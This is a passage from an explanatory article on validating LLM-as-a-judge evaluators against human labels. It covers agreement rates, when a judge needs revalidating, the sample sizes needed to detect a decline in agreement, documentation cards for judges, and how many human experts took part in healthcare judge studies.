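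*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research-integrity norms, used a sample of this second kind. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of people on 90.8% of these and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest on covert requests, which hide their purpose, and people also agreed with each other least on these. An unstratified sample might have contained too few covert requests to show this. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the full set of responses, so checking only the cases where they disagreed would have found only some of the verdicts that people rejected.

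The judges sometimes returned no usable verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable verdict on about 4.5% of 21,600 responses. These are obvious cases to send to people.

### When to validate a judge again

An agreement figure is measured for a particular judge, rubric and set of rated models, and a change in any of these can make it out of date. How much new human work is needed depends on what changed. If only the judge has changed, the developer can run the new version on the old cases and compare its judgments with the existing human labels. If the rubric has changed, people have to label the cases again, because they applied different criteria the first time. If the rated models have changed, the developer needs new answers as well as new labels, because the old sample contains nothing the new models wrote.

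The judge can change without the developer doing anything, for instance if a provider updates the model but keeps its name. The old cases are therefore worth rerunning on a schedule, including some that nobody has used to adjust the judge's prompt.

The smaller the decline in agreement a developer wants to detect, the more cases people need to check. If agreement was 90%, about 70 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 cases. These figures treat the original 90% as exact, so a real comparison would need more. A weekly sample of 50 is too small to detect either decline reliably in one week, but the developer can combine several weeks.

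Other people can tell whether a judge's validation is still current only if the developer has recorded how it was done. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a set of 45 questions in five groups, called cards, that cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trials used to develop the judge, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Several questions concern problems that an agreement figure can hide:

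- whether the test set included hard cases
- which prompts and models the developer tried before choosing one, and why the trials stopped
- whether the criteria changed during those trials, and what they miss
- the judge model's version and the date of use
- whether the results include breakdowns as well as averages
- how the developer plans to maintain or retire the judge

The cards make these choices visible but don't set a standard for them, so a developer could answer every question honestly and still use a judge that is too weak for the job. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask what harm a wrong result could do, which a developer needs to know to work out when asking a person is worth the cost. It would be even more useful to state in advance what would trigger a new round of human ratings, such as a new model version or a fall in agreement by a set amount.

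Even basic validation often involves few or no human experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the human experts who helped validate judges in 49 studies. Thirteen studies used none, 21 used between one and four, and only five used 20 or more. Three careful specialists may be enough for a narrow task, so the number of experts doesn't measure quality by itself. But the 13 studies without experts have no expert labels to check a later version of the judge against.
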